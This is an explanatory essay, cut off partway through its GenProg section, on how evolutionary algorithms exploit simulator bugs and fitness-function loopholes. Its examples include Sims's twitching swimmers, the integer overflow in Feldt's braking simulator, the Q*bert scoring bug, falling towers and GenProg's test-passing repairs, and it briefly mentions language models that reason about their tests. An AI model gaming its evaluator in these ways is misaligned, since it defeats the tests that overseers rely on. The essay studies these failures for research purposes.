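# How artificial evolution exploits simulator bugs and fitness-function loopholes without intent

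## What is artificial evolution, and what does it mean for it to exploit its evaluator?

Artificial evolution is a design method in which a computer program makes many candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one, keeps the best and fills the next round with altered copies of those. Such a program is called an evolutionary algorithm (genetic algorithms are one kind). Engineers and scientists have used the method to design lenses, repair faulty software and control the cables that brake landing aircraft. It borrows its logic from biology but needs no living matter. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that evolution happens wherever there is replication, variation and a difference in fitness, whatever the medium.

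Usually the experimenter supplies a fitness function, a rule that gives each candidate's behaviour a numerical score, and the program breeds from the high scorers. More open-ended systems have no explicit fitness function. Digital organisms compete for memory or processor time, and the ones that copy themselves best persist.

Since the 1990s, experimenters using artificial evolution have repeatedly examined a candidate with a very high score and found that it owed the score to an arithmetic error in the simulator or to a rule that rewarded the wrong thing. Nobody designed the candidate to exploit the flaw, and the program had no information that the flaw existed.

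### One generation of Sims's creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, evolved creatures that could swim, walk, jump or follow a light in a simulated three-dimensional world. He did not design their bodies or nervous systems.

Each creature begins as a genotype, the encoded description that the program copies and mutates. In Sims's system the genotype is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node describes one rigid block, including its dimensions, the type of joint that attaches it to its parent block, and how far that joint can turn. An arrow sets the next block's position on its parent, its angle and its scale. A node with an arrow to itself can produce a chain of similar segments, and two arrows to the same node produce a pair of matching limbs. Each node also contains a smaller graph that describes how sensors, artificial neurons and effectors are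 connected. The sensors register joint angles, contact and the direction of a light. The neurons combine those signals using simple functions such as sums, comparisons and waves, and the effectors turn the results into forces at the joints.

The program traces the graph from its root, laying down blocks to build the creature. The creature's body and wiring together are the phenotype. A quick check gives zero fitness to any creature that has too many parts or blocks that stay stuck inside one another. The program runs the rest in a simulated world for perhaps ten simulated seconds. A swimmer's fitness is the speed of its centre of mass, with more weight on the final phase so that a single shove at the start is not enough.

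Sims's populations typically held 300 creatures, and selection then kept the 60 with the highest scores. Their offspring filled the 240 empty places, and fitter survivors had more offspring. The program made 40% of the offspring by copying a single parent. It made another 30% by crossover, which copies one parent's nodes up to some point and then switches to the other's, and the remaining 30% by grafting a piece of one parent's graph onto the other's. Mutation changed numbers in the copies, redirected some arrows and occasionally added a node, with small changes more common than large ones. Then the cycle began again.

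Sims ran each evolution for 50 to 100 generations of 300 creatures, which makes at most 15,000 to 30,000 tests per run, or about 12,000 to 24,000 if the program did not retest survivors. Thirty thousand tests of ten seconds each come to about three and a half days of simulated time, less whatever the program saved by cutting short the tests of creatures that were hardly moving. A 32-processor machine could get through that in around three hours. These tests cover a small sample of the possible creatures, whose number is unlimited because the genotype has no fixed size. Cumulative selection makes the sample go further than its size suggests. Each generation starts from the best of the one before, so the program keeps small gains and builds on them.

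Sims ran many separate evolutions and inspected the most successful creatures from each. He did not watch most of the process, so for 50 or 100 generations the score alone determined which creatures survived.

### The evaluator and its faults

The evaluator is everything that goes into producing the score. It has three parts, which can go wrong separately. The simulator (or, in some experiments, real hardware) determines what happens. The test data are the situations that a candidate meets, such as the positions of the light in several trials for Sims's light-followers. The fitness function turns what happened into a number.

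An exploit is a solution that scores well because the evaluator is faulty or measures the wrong thing, rather than because it does the intended task. The fault is a simulator bug if the evaluator computes the world incorrectly. Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt, in 1997, evolved aircraft-braking controllers that produced forces too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so a ruinous landing counted as perfectly gentle. The fault is a fitness loophole if the simulator works correctly but the scoring allows a high score without the task being done. For example, Sims rewarded average speed over the ground and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over.

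Cases involving faulty test data are a little harder to classify. In another case from the collection, the experimenters wanted simulated agents to learn which items were poisonous, but food and poison always alternated. The winning neural networks ignored the items and alternated between eating and refusing. The simulator worked correctly, so by the definitions above this is a fitness loophole, although the fix was to shuffle the items rather than rewrite the fitness function.

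The word "intended" in the definition of an exploit refers to what the experimenter intended. A falling tower is an exploit because Sims wanted locomotion. If he had wanted to study toppling, the same creature with the same score would have been a fine result. The definition therefore leaves open whether evolution itself intends anything.

### Blind variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave a general account of this kind of search in a 1960 paper about creative thought. He argued that new knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention, which means producing trials without knowing which will work, then keeping those that do. *Without Miracles*, Gary Cziko's book on selection theory, quotes Campbell's statement that the process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge".

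Campbell was vaguer about what "blind" meant. According to *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022), his 1960 paper gave examples and a few suggested criteria instead of a definition, never required the variations to be random, and did not cite Darwin. Campbell later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", but the new term did not catch on.

Biology offers a sharper definition of blind mutation, which Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let *u* be the probability that variant A mutates into variant a, let *v* be the probability of the reverse, and let *w* stand for fitness. Mutation is directed if *u* > *v* and the reason is that *w*(a) > *w*(A). Otherwise it is undirected, which is what biologists mean by blind. Some mutations can therefore be far more likely than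 others in a blind process, as long as their usefulness is not the reason.

Sims's mutations fit this well. They favour small changes over large ones whether or not small changes help. By the fiftieth generation the mutations start from good swimmers, so they are more likely to produce a good swimmer than they were at the outset. Kronfeldner separates this effect of past selection from any influence of present usefulness on which variants arise. Simonton reaches a similar conclusion about ideas in a person's head. Simonton's measure of how "sighted" a variation is multiplies three quantities: how readily it comes to mind, how useful it proves, and how much its maker knew about that usefulness beforehand. A variation made with no such knowledge therefore scores zero, however useful it proves.

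Whether human thinking is blind in either sense has long been disputed. Kronfeldner reports the critics' reply that people come up with useful ideas more often precisely because they think them useful. The evolutionary algorithm is easier to judge because we can read its mutation rule. Human knowledge enters the algorithm through Sims's choice of blocks, joints and neurons, but that doesn't include knowledge of the simulator's errors, since he would presumably have fixed any he knew about.

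### Measures under pressure

Blind variation explains where the candidates come from, and Goodhart's law, from economics, describes the problem with the score. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is broader and came later.

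In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) state the law in a form that applies to machines as well as central banks. In their version, people can use a metric to improve a system, but past some point further optimisation does no good or does harm. They distinguish several ways this happens. Lehman and colleagues apply the law directly to fitness functions, and add that a loophole is often functionally simpler to reach than the outcome the experimenter wanted.

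*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) formally analyses what happens when selection keeps only the fraction α of candidates that score highest on a measure *M*, which differs from the true goal *G* by an error ξ. As α shrinks towards zero, the outcome depends on the tails of the distributions of *G* and ξ, that is, on how often extreme values occur. If extreme values of *G* are more common than extreme errors, selecting on *M* remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the correlation between *M* and *G* falls to zero and further selection gains nothing. Beyond that, the correlation turns negative, and selecting harder on *M* lowers the expected *G*. A simulator bug could easily lead to this last case, because water resistance limits how fast a real paddling stroke can go and may not limit a creature that gets its speed from a rounding error. The result does not depend on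 anyone wanting *M* to be high.

Campbell, who proposed the blind-variation theory, also described how people exploit an evaluation. In the 1970s, writing about the evaluation of government programmes, he proposed what is now called Campbell's law: the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the test, and argued in their defence that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test.

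### Intent, and a model of the evaluator

The Texarkana contractors knew what would decide their pay and chose their lessons accordingly. They had a model of the evaluator, meaning an internal representation of how the score is determined, and they used it to choose what to do. They also had intent, meaning they chose an action because they represented it as bringing about a goal. People usually have both, but they can have one without the other. For example, a contestant who wants to win a prize but has no idea what the judges reward has intent without a model.

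Sims's algorithm, as described, has neither. The program uses the score only to decide which creatures survive and how many children each will have. The mutation step does not use it. The creatures' nervous systems don't receive it either, since their sensors register only joint angles, contact and light, so a swimmer gets no information during its ten-second simulation that distance counts. A creature that follows light does steer by something outside itself, and a generous reader might call that a very thin sort of goal, but the creature still isn't responding to its score.

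The program as a whole contains the evaluator and runs it thousands of times, but does not represent it. The program scores each creature by testing it after it has been created, and uses the score only to decide what to copy. The closest it comes to forecasting is the shortcut already mentioned, in which it estimates a creature's fitness partway through the test and stops the hopeless cases. This saves computing time but does not steer mutation towards designs that will score well.

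The surviving genotypes don't meet the definition of a model either, though they come closer. After a hundred generations, they contain a good deal of information about what the evaluator rewards, much as the shape of a fish contains information about water. But no part of the algorithm uses that information to predict the score of an untried design.

From the outside, the contractors and the falling towers look much the same, since both score highly without doing the task. Exploitation may not require intent, only enough variation, selection on the score, and an error for selection to act on. If so, an exploit is not by itself evidence that anything meant to cheat.

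### The two collections

Much of the evidence comes from a collection by Lehman and colleagues, which first appeared in 2018. The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Until then, most of these stories had circulated by word of mouth, because researchers who hit a bug tend to fix it and move on. The contributors of the chosen anecdotes, including Sims, became co-authors, so the accounts are largely first-hand. The anecdotes fall into four groups. The first two, misspecified fitness functions and "unintended debugging" of simulators and hardware, contain the exploits. The other two cover results that exceeded expectations and convergence with biology.

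In the 2020 journal version, Lehman and colleagues grant that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. Their stories describe it less carefully, as finding "another cheat" or getting up to "creative mischief". Those phrases are figures of speech and have no bearing on whether the programs intended anything.

In August 2026, a sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), gathered 26 anecdotes representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Two of its authors were among the organisers of the first collection. Sixteen of the anecdotes are new accounts from the scientists involved, and the others come from interviews and publications. Besides evolution, the sequel covers reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, and large models trained on internet text, some of which can read and reason about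 the tests they face. It mostly leaves out experiments staged to see whether a model will manipulate or coerce someone, and concentrates on behaviour that surprised researchers who were working on something else.

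## How did evolved creatures and controllers exploit errors in simulators?

A physics simulator calculates where every object will be a fraction of a second later, moves the objects there and repeats the calculation, without computing what happens in between. Its formulas are designed for the situations its programmers had in mind, and it stores each number in a fixed amount of memory. These simplifications do little harm in most uses, but in artificial evolution the resulting errors sometimes give a candidate a higher score than a correct calculation would, and the evolutionary program then keeps and copies that candidate.

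### Sims's swimmers and the Euler method

Sims's first simulator moved its creatures by the Euler method, the simplest way to calculate motion in time steps. The method treats a body part's velocity and the force on it as constant during each step. Lehman and colleagues report that this worked well for typical motion, but that errors could build up when parts moved faster. Sims was selecting for swimming speed, and some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

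A little algebra shows why twitching pays. Take a fin on a springy joint, swinging back and forth. Let *x* be its displacement, *v* its velocity and *w* its angular frequency, which measures how fast it swings, in radians per second. The joint pulls the fin back with an acceleration of −*w*²*x*. For each unit of mass, the fin's energy is

*E* = ½(*v*² + *w*²*x*²)

and without muscles or friction this should never change. An Euler step of length *dt* makes two replacements:

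*x* becomes *x* + *v* *dt*

*v* becomes *v* − *w*²*x* *dt*

Put the new values into the formula for energy and multiply out. The terms that contain *x* times *v* cancel, which leaves

new *E* = *E* × (1 + (*w* *dt*)²)

The factor is always greater than one, so every step adds energy, wherever the fin is in its swing. On a graph of velocity against suitably scaled position, the true motion follows a circle. Each Euler step follows a tangent, so the step always ends outside the circle, where the energy is higher.

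Suppose each step is 0.01 seconds. A fin with *w* = 20 per second, or about three full swings a second, gains 4% in energy at each step. After a hundred steps, or one second, it has about fifty times its starting energy. A fin with *w* = 2, which takes about three seconds per swing, gains only 4% over the whole second. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Sims's experiment, but the step size is plausible, since the integrator he used later typically took one to five steps per thirtieth of a second.

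Water resistance sharpens the contrast between the slow and fast fins. If drag takes away 1% of the energy per step, the factor becomes roughly 1 − 0.01 + (*w* *dt*)². The slow fin now loses about 60% of its energy in a second, as it should, but the fast one still multiplies its energy about nineteen times. This would explain how the Euler method could look sound to someone watching ordinary paddling, since drag removed more energy than the error added. The actual evolved creatures are more complicated, with muscles driving the fins and stops limiting the joints, but a fin that swings harder also pushes harder on the water.

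It also makes sense that the twitching parts were small, because in the system Sims published, shrinking a part reduces its mass faster than the strength of its joint, so small parts can change direction more quickly. Sims had capped the strength of every joint, which would normally limit the power a creature could put into the water, but the integration error added energy that the cap didn't limit.

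Sims had a good reason to start with the Euler method, which needs only one calculation of the forces per step. *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* (Ray, 2000) reports Sims's comments that the physics was the hardest part of the code to write and took more than 95% of the computing time. Sims's published system used a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which calculates the forces several times per step, estimates its own error and shortens the step when the error is too large. After the bugs were repaired, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

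Lehman and colleagues published this account 24 years after the event, but there is also footage from the time. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) links to 1994 footage that includes "bloopers", outtakes showing methods of cheating that Sims had not expected.

### Contacts that gave back too much

Sims also tried to evolve jumpers, but the collision code had a bug. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare the results to impossibly strong grasshoppers. Because the fitness function rewarded height, the program bred from the creatures that triggered the bug.

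No real animal could do this, because when two parts of one body collide, they push on each other equally and in opposite directions, so the collision alone cannot lift the body's centre of mass. Either the two simulated forces did not balance, or the error slammed one part against the floor. Some of Sims's other creatures evolved paddle-like limbs and travelled by hitting themselves with them, which worked because the simulator did not conserve momentum properly. This may have been the same fault in a different task.

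Simulators often get contacts wrong because they update positions only at discrete time steps, so solid objects sometimes overlap before the program detects a collision. A common remedy is a penalty spring, an imaginary spring that pushes the objects apart with a force proportional to how deeply they overlap. Sims's published system used such springs for slow contacts.

Suppose a one-kilogram block hits the floor at two metres per second, and the program again steps 0.01 seconds at a time. In the worst case, the block touches the floor just after a step begins and is two centimetres deep by the next calculation. A real springy floor would have slowed the block as it sank, turning its energy of motion into compression. The simulated block met no resistance, so it still has its full two joules. But the program now treats the spring as compressed by two centimetres, which, at a stiffness of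 10,000 newtons per metre, creates another ½ × 10,000 × 0.02² = 2 joules. Even if the program calculates everything perfectly from then on, the block leaves the floor with four joules and bounces twice as high as it should.

If *k* is the stiffness of the spring and *m* the mass of the block, the extra energy is at most (*k*/*m*) *dt*² times the block's existing energy. A mass on a spring oscillates at an angular frequency *w*, where *w*² = *k*/*m*, so this factor is (*w* *dt*)², as in the Euler calculation. Making the time step ten times shorter cuts this limit by a factor of 100, for example from 100% to 1%.

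Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots, built from small cells of muscle-like and supporting material, to travel across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how long a time step it could use for each robot, on the assumption that a body with more cells would be less stable. It therefore used short steps for large robots and long steps for small ones.

The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which lengthened the simulator's time step. Lehman and colleagues explain that the bottom cells then sank into the ground between calculations without the simulator detecting a collision. The physics engine pushed them up to correct the overlap, and the robots sank in again. They vibrated quickly across the ground, propelled largely by this corrective force.

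The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, which drained the extra energy. They also raised the minimum robot size so that the simulator no longer used the longest time steps, and adjusted the time-step formula to reduce sinking.

A genotype in Cheney's experiment could make its own test less accurate by producing a smaller body, whereas Sims's creatures all faced the same integrator and gained from its errors only by moving in the right way. Removing cells is about as simple as a mutation can be, and the program could not distinguish a robot that was faster because it was better built from one that was faster because the simulator updated it less often.

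### Robots that climbed walls and atoms in one place

In the video game NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), players train robots that evolve while the game is running. Players put walls around their robots to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots instead kept evolving a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls and over the top. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the game's engine. They don't explain what the bug did, but a fault in the contact between robot and wall would fit the description. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots evolved to walk around walls, as they do in the version released in 2005.

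The wiggle evolved consistently. Most accounts of exploits describe only a run or two, so readers can't tell whether another run would have produced the same exploit.

Evolution can also exploit errors in simulators that don't model movement. William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with physicists who were looking for new arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow football-shaped molecules called buckyballs. Stable arrangements have low energy, so the algorithm treated lower energy as fitter, calculating it with the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The winning arrangement had every atom at the same point in space, because the model wrongly gave it a very low energy.

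Lehman and colleagues do not give the physicists' formula, but a well-known type of formula has this defect. It combines a repulsion that levels off when two atoms come very close with an attraction that grows without limit. The formula works well at the distances found in real materials, where the repulsion is stronger at close range. At far smaller distances, which don't matter for studying real carbon, the attraction is stronger and the calculated energy plunges. Each atom interacts with all the others, so putting 60 atoms on one point would bring 1,770 pairs into the faulty range at once and give a lower calculated energy than any other arrangement.

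The physicists were irritated and asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics. Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. The physicists then changed the model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same point, and the team ran the evolution again. The new run also produced excellent energies but broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Their model had passed its earlier tests, but those tests covered only arrangements that a physicist would think of trying, and the algorithm's mutations were not limited to these.

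### Taylor and Massey's exploding creatures

*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (Taylor and Massey, 2001) describes rebuilding Sims's system on a commercial physics engine, which one might expect to have fewer errors than the physics code Sims had to write himself. Taylor and Massey had worked at MathEngine, the company that made the engine, and ran the experiments on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000. They kept most of Sims's design, including the population size and run length, but gave the joints more sophisticated motors and replaced his blocks with round-ended cylinders, whose collisions take less computation to detect.

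Taylor and Massey generally used a time step of 0.05 seconds, five times as long as in the illustrations above. With a simple Euler method, our fin with *w* = 20 would double its energy at every step and have about a million times its initial energy after one second. MathEngine used a more elaborate method, a constraint solver, which calculates the forces needed to keep the joints together and stop solid parts from overlapping. Although they had tried in various ways to restrict the forces at the joints, creatures sometimes evolved that moved too violently for the solver at that step size. Numerical errors built up until the solver could no longer find a solution. The engine then calculated false velocities, and the creature's parts flew off in random directions.

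The researchers counted the warnings that the engine issued when a simulation was close to breaking down, and stopped a creature's test if there were too many. They also stopped any test in which impossibly high velocities showed that the creature had already exploded. A shorter time step would have made explosions rarer, but it would have made every test longer, and a run already took between four and eight hours.

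Taylor and Massey's account shows selection moving a population toward behavior the simulator could not handle. They rewarded movement, more forceful creatures tended to move further, and sufficiently forceful creatures broke the engine. Without the checks, a fitness function that measures distance would presumably have rewarded creatures that exploded. Taylor and Massey do not say that exploding creatures won, however, so their account is weaker evidence of exploitation than Sims's twitching swimmers.

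Taylor and Massey later tried a newer version of MathEngine, which was much more stable, and rival products such as Havok. All of them had weaknesses in some situations, and Taylor and Massey concluded that evolutionary work "will almost inevitably" run into them. Sims had similarly warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any energy leak in the simulation, even one caused by rounding. Both statements are judgements by people who had built such systems, not measurements of how often the problem occurs. Taylor and Massey had also worked for the company that made MathEngine.

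Researchers can also make a simulation more stable by restricting what can evolve. In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami used the open-source Open Dynamics Engine to evolve creatures that throw a block as far as possible. To keep the simulation stable, they allowed each joint to turn about only one axis. This left a smaller range of possible bodies than in Sims's work, where joints could turn about several axes.

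### The aircraft brake and the number that wrapped around

In Feldt's aircraft-braking experiment, the faulty part was a number. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a system in which an incoming plane hooks a cable that unwinds from a drum at each end. A computer controller sets the brake pressure on the drums once for every ten metres of cable, based on little more than how much cable has run out and how fast the drum is turning. It must stop planes of 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. It must do so without putting more than 360,000 newtons on the cable or decelerating the pilot at more than 2.8 times the acceleration of gravity.

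A plane that arrives at 100 metres per second must decelerate at an average of about 1.5 times gravity to stop in the available distance, so a controller that brakes too gently at first has almost no time to recover. The fitness function added up penalties for breaking each limit and for stopping in the wrong place, so a perfect controller scored zero.

Feldt expected evolution to need many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, it produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no mistake in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The overflow was in the calculation for the moment when the plane's hook catches the cable, and it sometimes turned a destructive force into zero.

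Overflow happens because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of binary digits. With 16 digits, it can store the whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. Adding one to 65,535 gives 65,536, which in binary is a 1 followed by sixteen zeros. There is no room for the 1, so the computer drops it and stores zero, just as a mechanical car odometer rolls over to zero after 99,999. In general, the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing the result by 65,536.

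Suppose, as an illustration, that a simulator stored the force on the cable this way. A force of 393,216 newtons is well over Feldt's limit of 360,000, but the computer would store it as zero because it is exactly six times 65,536. A force of 400,000 newtons would be stored as 6,784. Both would pass the check against the limit, as would any other force, because no stored number could be as large as the limit.

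Real simulators generally use more digits, and the details of this one are uncertain. The anecdote's title refers to floating-point overflow. Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation, and on most machines they overflow to a special value for infinity, not to zero. The story makes more sense if the program converted the force to a whole number at some point. How the planes stopped is also unclear. Under the scoring rules Feldt published in 1998, a controller had to bring the plane to rest near a target distance, and a force that was always zero would never do that. Perhaps the overflow affected only the recorded strain, or only some of the steps, or the 1997 version used different scoring rules.

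It is easier to understand why evolution found the overflow so quickly. The evolved programs were formulas built by joining arithmetic operations at random, and multiplying a few large quantities together soon produces a number big enough to overflow. Good braking is harder to find because it needs pressures in a narrow range that depends on the plane.

Feldt's published results suggest how hard it was to solve the problem legitimately. In the 1998 experiment, each run kept a population of 1,000 programs for 200 generations and tested each program on 25 landings, for a total of up to five million simulated landings. Feldt then tested the best program from each of 80 runs on 10,000 new landings. The best of these 80 programs failed 392 landings, and the average one failed about 1,300. Near-perfect results within a few generations were therefore a good reason for suspicion.

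In 1998, Feldt aimed to evolve many different controllers for the same brake, so that a majority could outvote one that made a mistake. He warned that the plan required an error-free evaluation environment, because it scored every program and was therefore "a single point of failure". A numeric overflow in the simulator would favour the same flaw in all the controllers, so a vote among them would not correct it.

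The next year, Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, proposed using evolved programs to find out which requirements of a system are difficult to meet. None of the 400 controllers he had by then broke the limit on the cable, and he suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might do. Given the earlier overflow, a faulty measurement could also explain this result, but that is less likely. Many of the same controllers did break the limits on deceleration and on the force at the hook, so the simulator was evidently registering large forces.

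### A million points at Q\*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, trying to change the colour of each one while avoiding enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used the game to test a 1970s evolutionary algorithm on modern neural networks. The network has about 1.7 million adjustable numbers and chooses joystick moves based on small grey images of the screen. In each generation, the algorithm makes 798 copies of the current network, adds random noise to all the numbers in each copy and lets every copy play one game. It then averages the 50 highest-scoring copies to make the next network, giving more weight to the better ones.

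The algorithm found two bugs. In the first, which was already known, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the pyramid after it, and both fall. The game awards points for the enemy's death but doesn't deduct a life for the player's, so the player can repeat this until the time limit. The second bug was new. After the player completes the first level through a particular sequence of moves, the game doesn't advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms blink and the score rises rapidly while the player hops about with no apparent purpose. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers had never heard of the bug, but they had worked on a different version.

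Q\*bert's score counter also wraps around to zero after 99,999. The researchers trained on the cumulative reward over a game, so the player kept its earlier points each time the display restarted. Unlike in the brake example, the wrapping did not produce the high score.

The figure of nearly a million comes from a game in which the trick worked. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on Q\*bert, then tested each in 30 more games that began with a random delay of up to 30 idle moves. The best network averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The deviation is larger than the average because the network triggered the bug in only 8 of the 30 games. The other two networks averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points and never reached the huge scores.

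An exploit this unreliable can still survive selection. The algorithm scores each noisy copy on a single game, so a copy that triggers the bug once goes to the top of the ranking. But the formula for the weights in the average uses only rank, so the best of the 50 counts for about 8% of the next network, whether it won by ten points or by a million. One lucky game therefore changes the network only slightly, and the exploit has to keep appearing among the top copies in later generations before the network uses it regularly.

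### The five-in-a-row player that crashed its opponents

Risto Miikkulainen's 1997 graduate course on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament between programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One entry was an evolved neural network adapted from a system for playing the board game Othello.

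A network playing on an infinite board must be able to specify distant squares. The entry used exponential output units, so a small increase in the network's internal signal produced a large jump on the board. A signal of 5 would specify a square about 150 places away, and a signal of 11.5 would specify one about 100,000 places away.

Lehman and colleagues report that networks evolved that opened with a move very far away and won many games. The opposing programs kept the board in memory and enlarged it whenever someone played outside it. At one byte per square, storing every square of a board 100,000 squares wide and 100,000 squares tall would take ten gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997. The opponents ran out of memory, crashed, and forfeited the match.

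Selection depended only on wins and losses, and a win by crash counted the same as a win by five in a row. The network could evolve this exploit without representing its opponent's memory. A mutation that strengthened the signal in one output unit would be enough, as long as the opponents kept crashing.

This case fits the definition of an exploit less neatly than the others, because the game worked correctly, the move was legal and the failure was in the opponents' software. The winning network exploited a fault in the programs that tested it if its task was to play five-in-a-row well, but if the task was to win the tournament, it did what its designer had entered it to do.

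## How did evolution score well without doing the task?

Most of the exploits described so far relied on a software bug, but a fitness loophole can exist even when the software works correctly. A fitness function is usually a short formula that stands in for a broader goal, such as walking or repairing a program, and a solution can score well on the formula without achieving that goal.

### Falling, standing and unfolding

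Sims rewarded creatures for their average ground speed during a ten-second test, and evolution produced tall, rigid ones that scored well by falling over. Lehman and colleagues add that some of them somersaulted, which carried them further.

The calculation is easy for a uniform pole of height *h* that tips over while its foot stays in place. Its centre of mass starts above the foot and ends up on the ground, a distance of *h*/2 away. If the test lasts *T* seconds, the average ground speed is

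*h* / (2*T*)

A ten-metre pole scores half a metre per second in a ten-second test by falling over, without using a muscle, and a pole twice as tall scores twice as much. The creature was already standing when the test began, so a tall body started with potential energy it had not produced, and the score largely measured that energy. Height was also easy to evolve, because in Sims's system the length of a block was a single number in the genotype, and mutation changed large numbers by larger amounts. Walking, by contrast, requires limbs, joints and a rhythm that all suit one another.

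Peter Krcah, a computer scientist in Prague, later bred creatures to jump, using a different simulator. He first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This usually worked, and produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. But the score included the centre of gravity's starting height, so a tall creature could score well without jumping, and some runs produced static towers. If the centre of gravity is halfway up, a 15-centimetre creature that jumps 7 centimetres scores 14.5, while a motionless 30-centimetre tower scores 15.

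Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest. A static tower now scored almost nothing. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their jumps appeared nearly ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top, like a head. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung into the air as the body turned over.

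A jumper has to supply the energy to lift its whole weight. In the somersault, the heavy head falls while the light pole rises, so gravity does most of the work, and a longer pole lifts the foot higher. The weak point in the rule was that it chose the lowest block once and then followed it for the rest of the test. If *z*ᵢ(*t*) is the height of block *i* at time *t*, and block *k* is the lowest one at the start, Krcah's score was

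max over *t* of *z*ₖ(*t*)

Sims had used a slightly different score for his own jumpers, the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment:

max over *t* of ( min over *i* of *z*ᵢ(*t*) )

The two formulas agree for a creature that jumps and stays upright, but they differ greatly for the somersaulting pole because its head is near the ground when its foot is in the air.

Taylor and Massey had similar trouble with swimmers. They generally scored a creature by how far its centre of mass moved during a test of 10 to 50 simulated seconds. They wanted creatures that kept swimming, but many runs selected creatures that gave one strong push and soon drifted to a halt.

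The length of the test matters here. In their simulated water, drag grew with the square of a body part's sideways speed. Suppose the whole creature slows at a rate of *k* times its speed squared. If it pushes off at speed *u*, then after *t* seconds it has travelled

(1/*k*) ln(1 + *kut*)

With *k* = 1 per metre and *u* = 5 metres per second, a creature that pushes once covers 3.9 metres in 10 seconds but only 5.5 metres in 50. A weak swimmer that keeps up 0.3 metres per second covers 3 metres in 10 seconds and 15 metres in 50, so the single push scores higher only in the shorter test. These numbers are illustrative, but Taylor and Massey suspected that longer tests would have favoured repeated thrusts in some of their runs. Longer tests also made each run slower, and no length could guarantee that a creature would keep going afterwards.

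The one-push swimmers are a milder case than the falling towers. They swam briefly, and a creature that repeated the push would have scored higher, so the fitness function still ranked the intended behaviour above the exploit. The population often got stuck anyway. Most of the random early creatures hardly moved, so one-push creatures took over, and no easy series of mutations led from them to continuous swimming. An exploit can win without having the highest possible score, as long as evolution reaches it first.

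Other creatures folded themselves up at the start and then unfolded in one direction. This shifted their centre of mass, which counted as distance travelled, though they had only changed shape. Taylor and Massey also tried scoring each creature by the movement of the body part that moved least. A body that unfolds while one end stays put then scores zero, but one that pushes off once and drifts still scores well.

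### How GenProg repairs a program

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software. Its creators, Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, described it in 2009 in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*. The user gives it a program, a few tests that the program passes, and one that it fails because of a bug.

GenProg first records which program statements run during each test. Mutation concentrates on the statements that run only in the failing test. It deletes a statement, swaps it with another, or inserts a copy of one from elsewhere in the program. It never writes a new statement, because a program that omits a check in one place probably makes the same check somewhere else. Crossover mixes each variant with the original program.

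The fitness function counts tests:

fitness = (old tests passed) + 10 × (bug tests passed)

GenProg gives a score of zero to any variant that does not compile, and about a third of variants did not compile. It keeps a population of 40 variants for at most ten generations and stops when one passes every test. It then discards any changes that the variant doesn't need to pass.

Weimer and colleagues illustrate the method with a short program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If the first number is zero, the program prints the right answer and then loops forever. The proper repair adds a command to exit after printing. But a variant that only prints the second number and exits also passes the bug test, because given 0 and 55 it correctly prints 55. Given 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029, when the answer is 21. With the five old tests they used, the original program scores 5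 and this nearly useless variant scores at least 10. The search ends only at the full score of 15, which the variant misses only because it fails some of the old tests.

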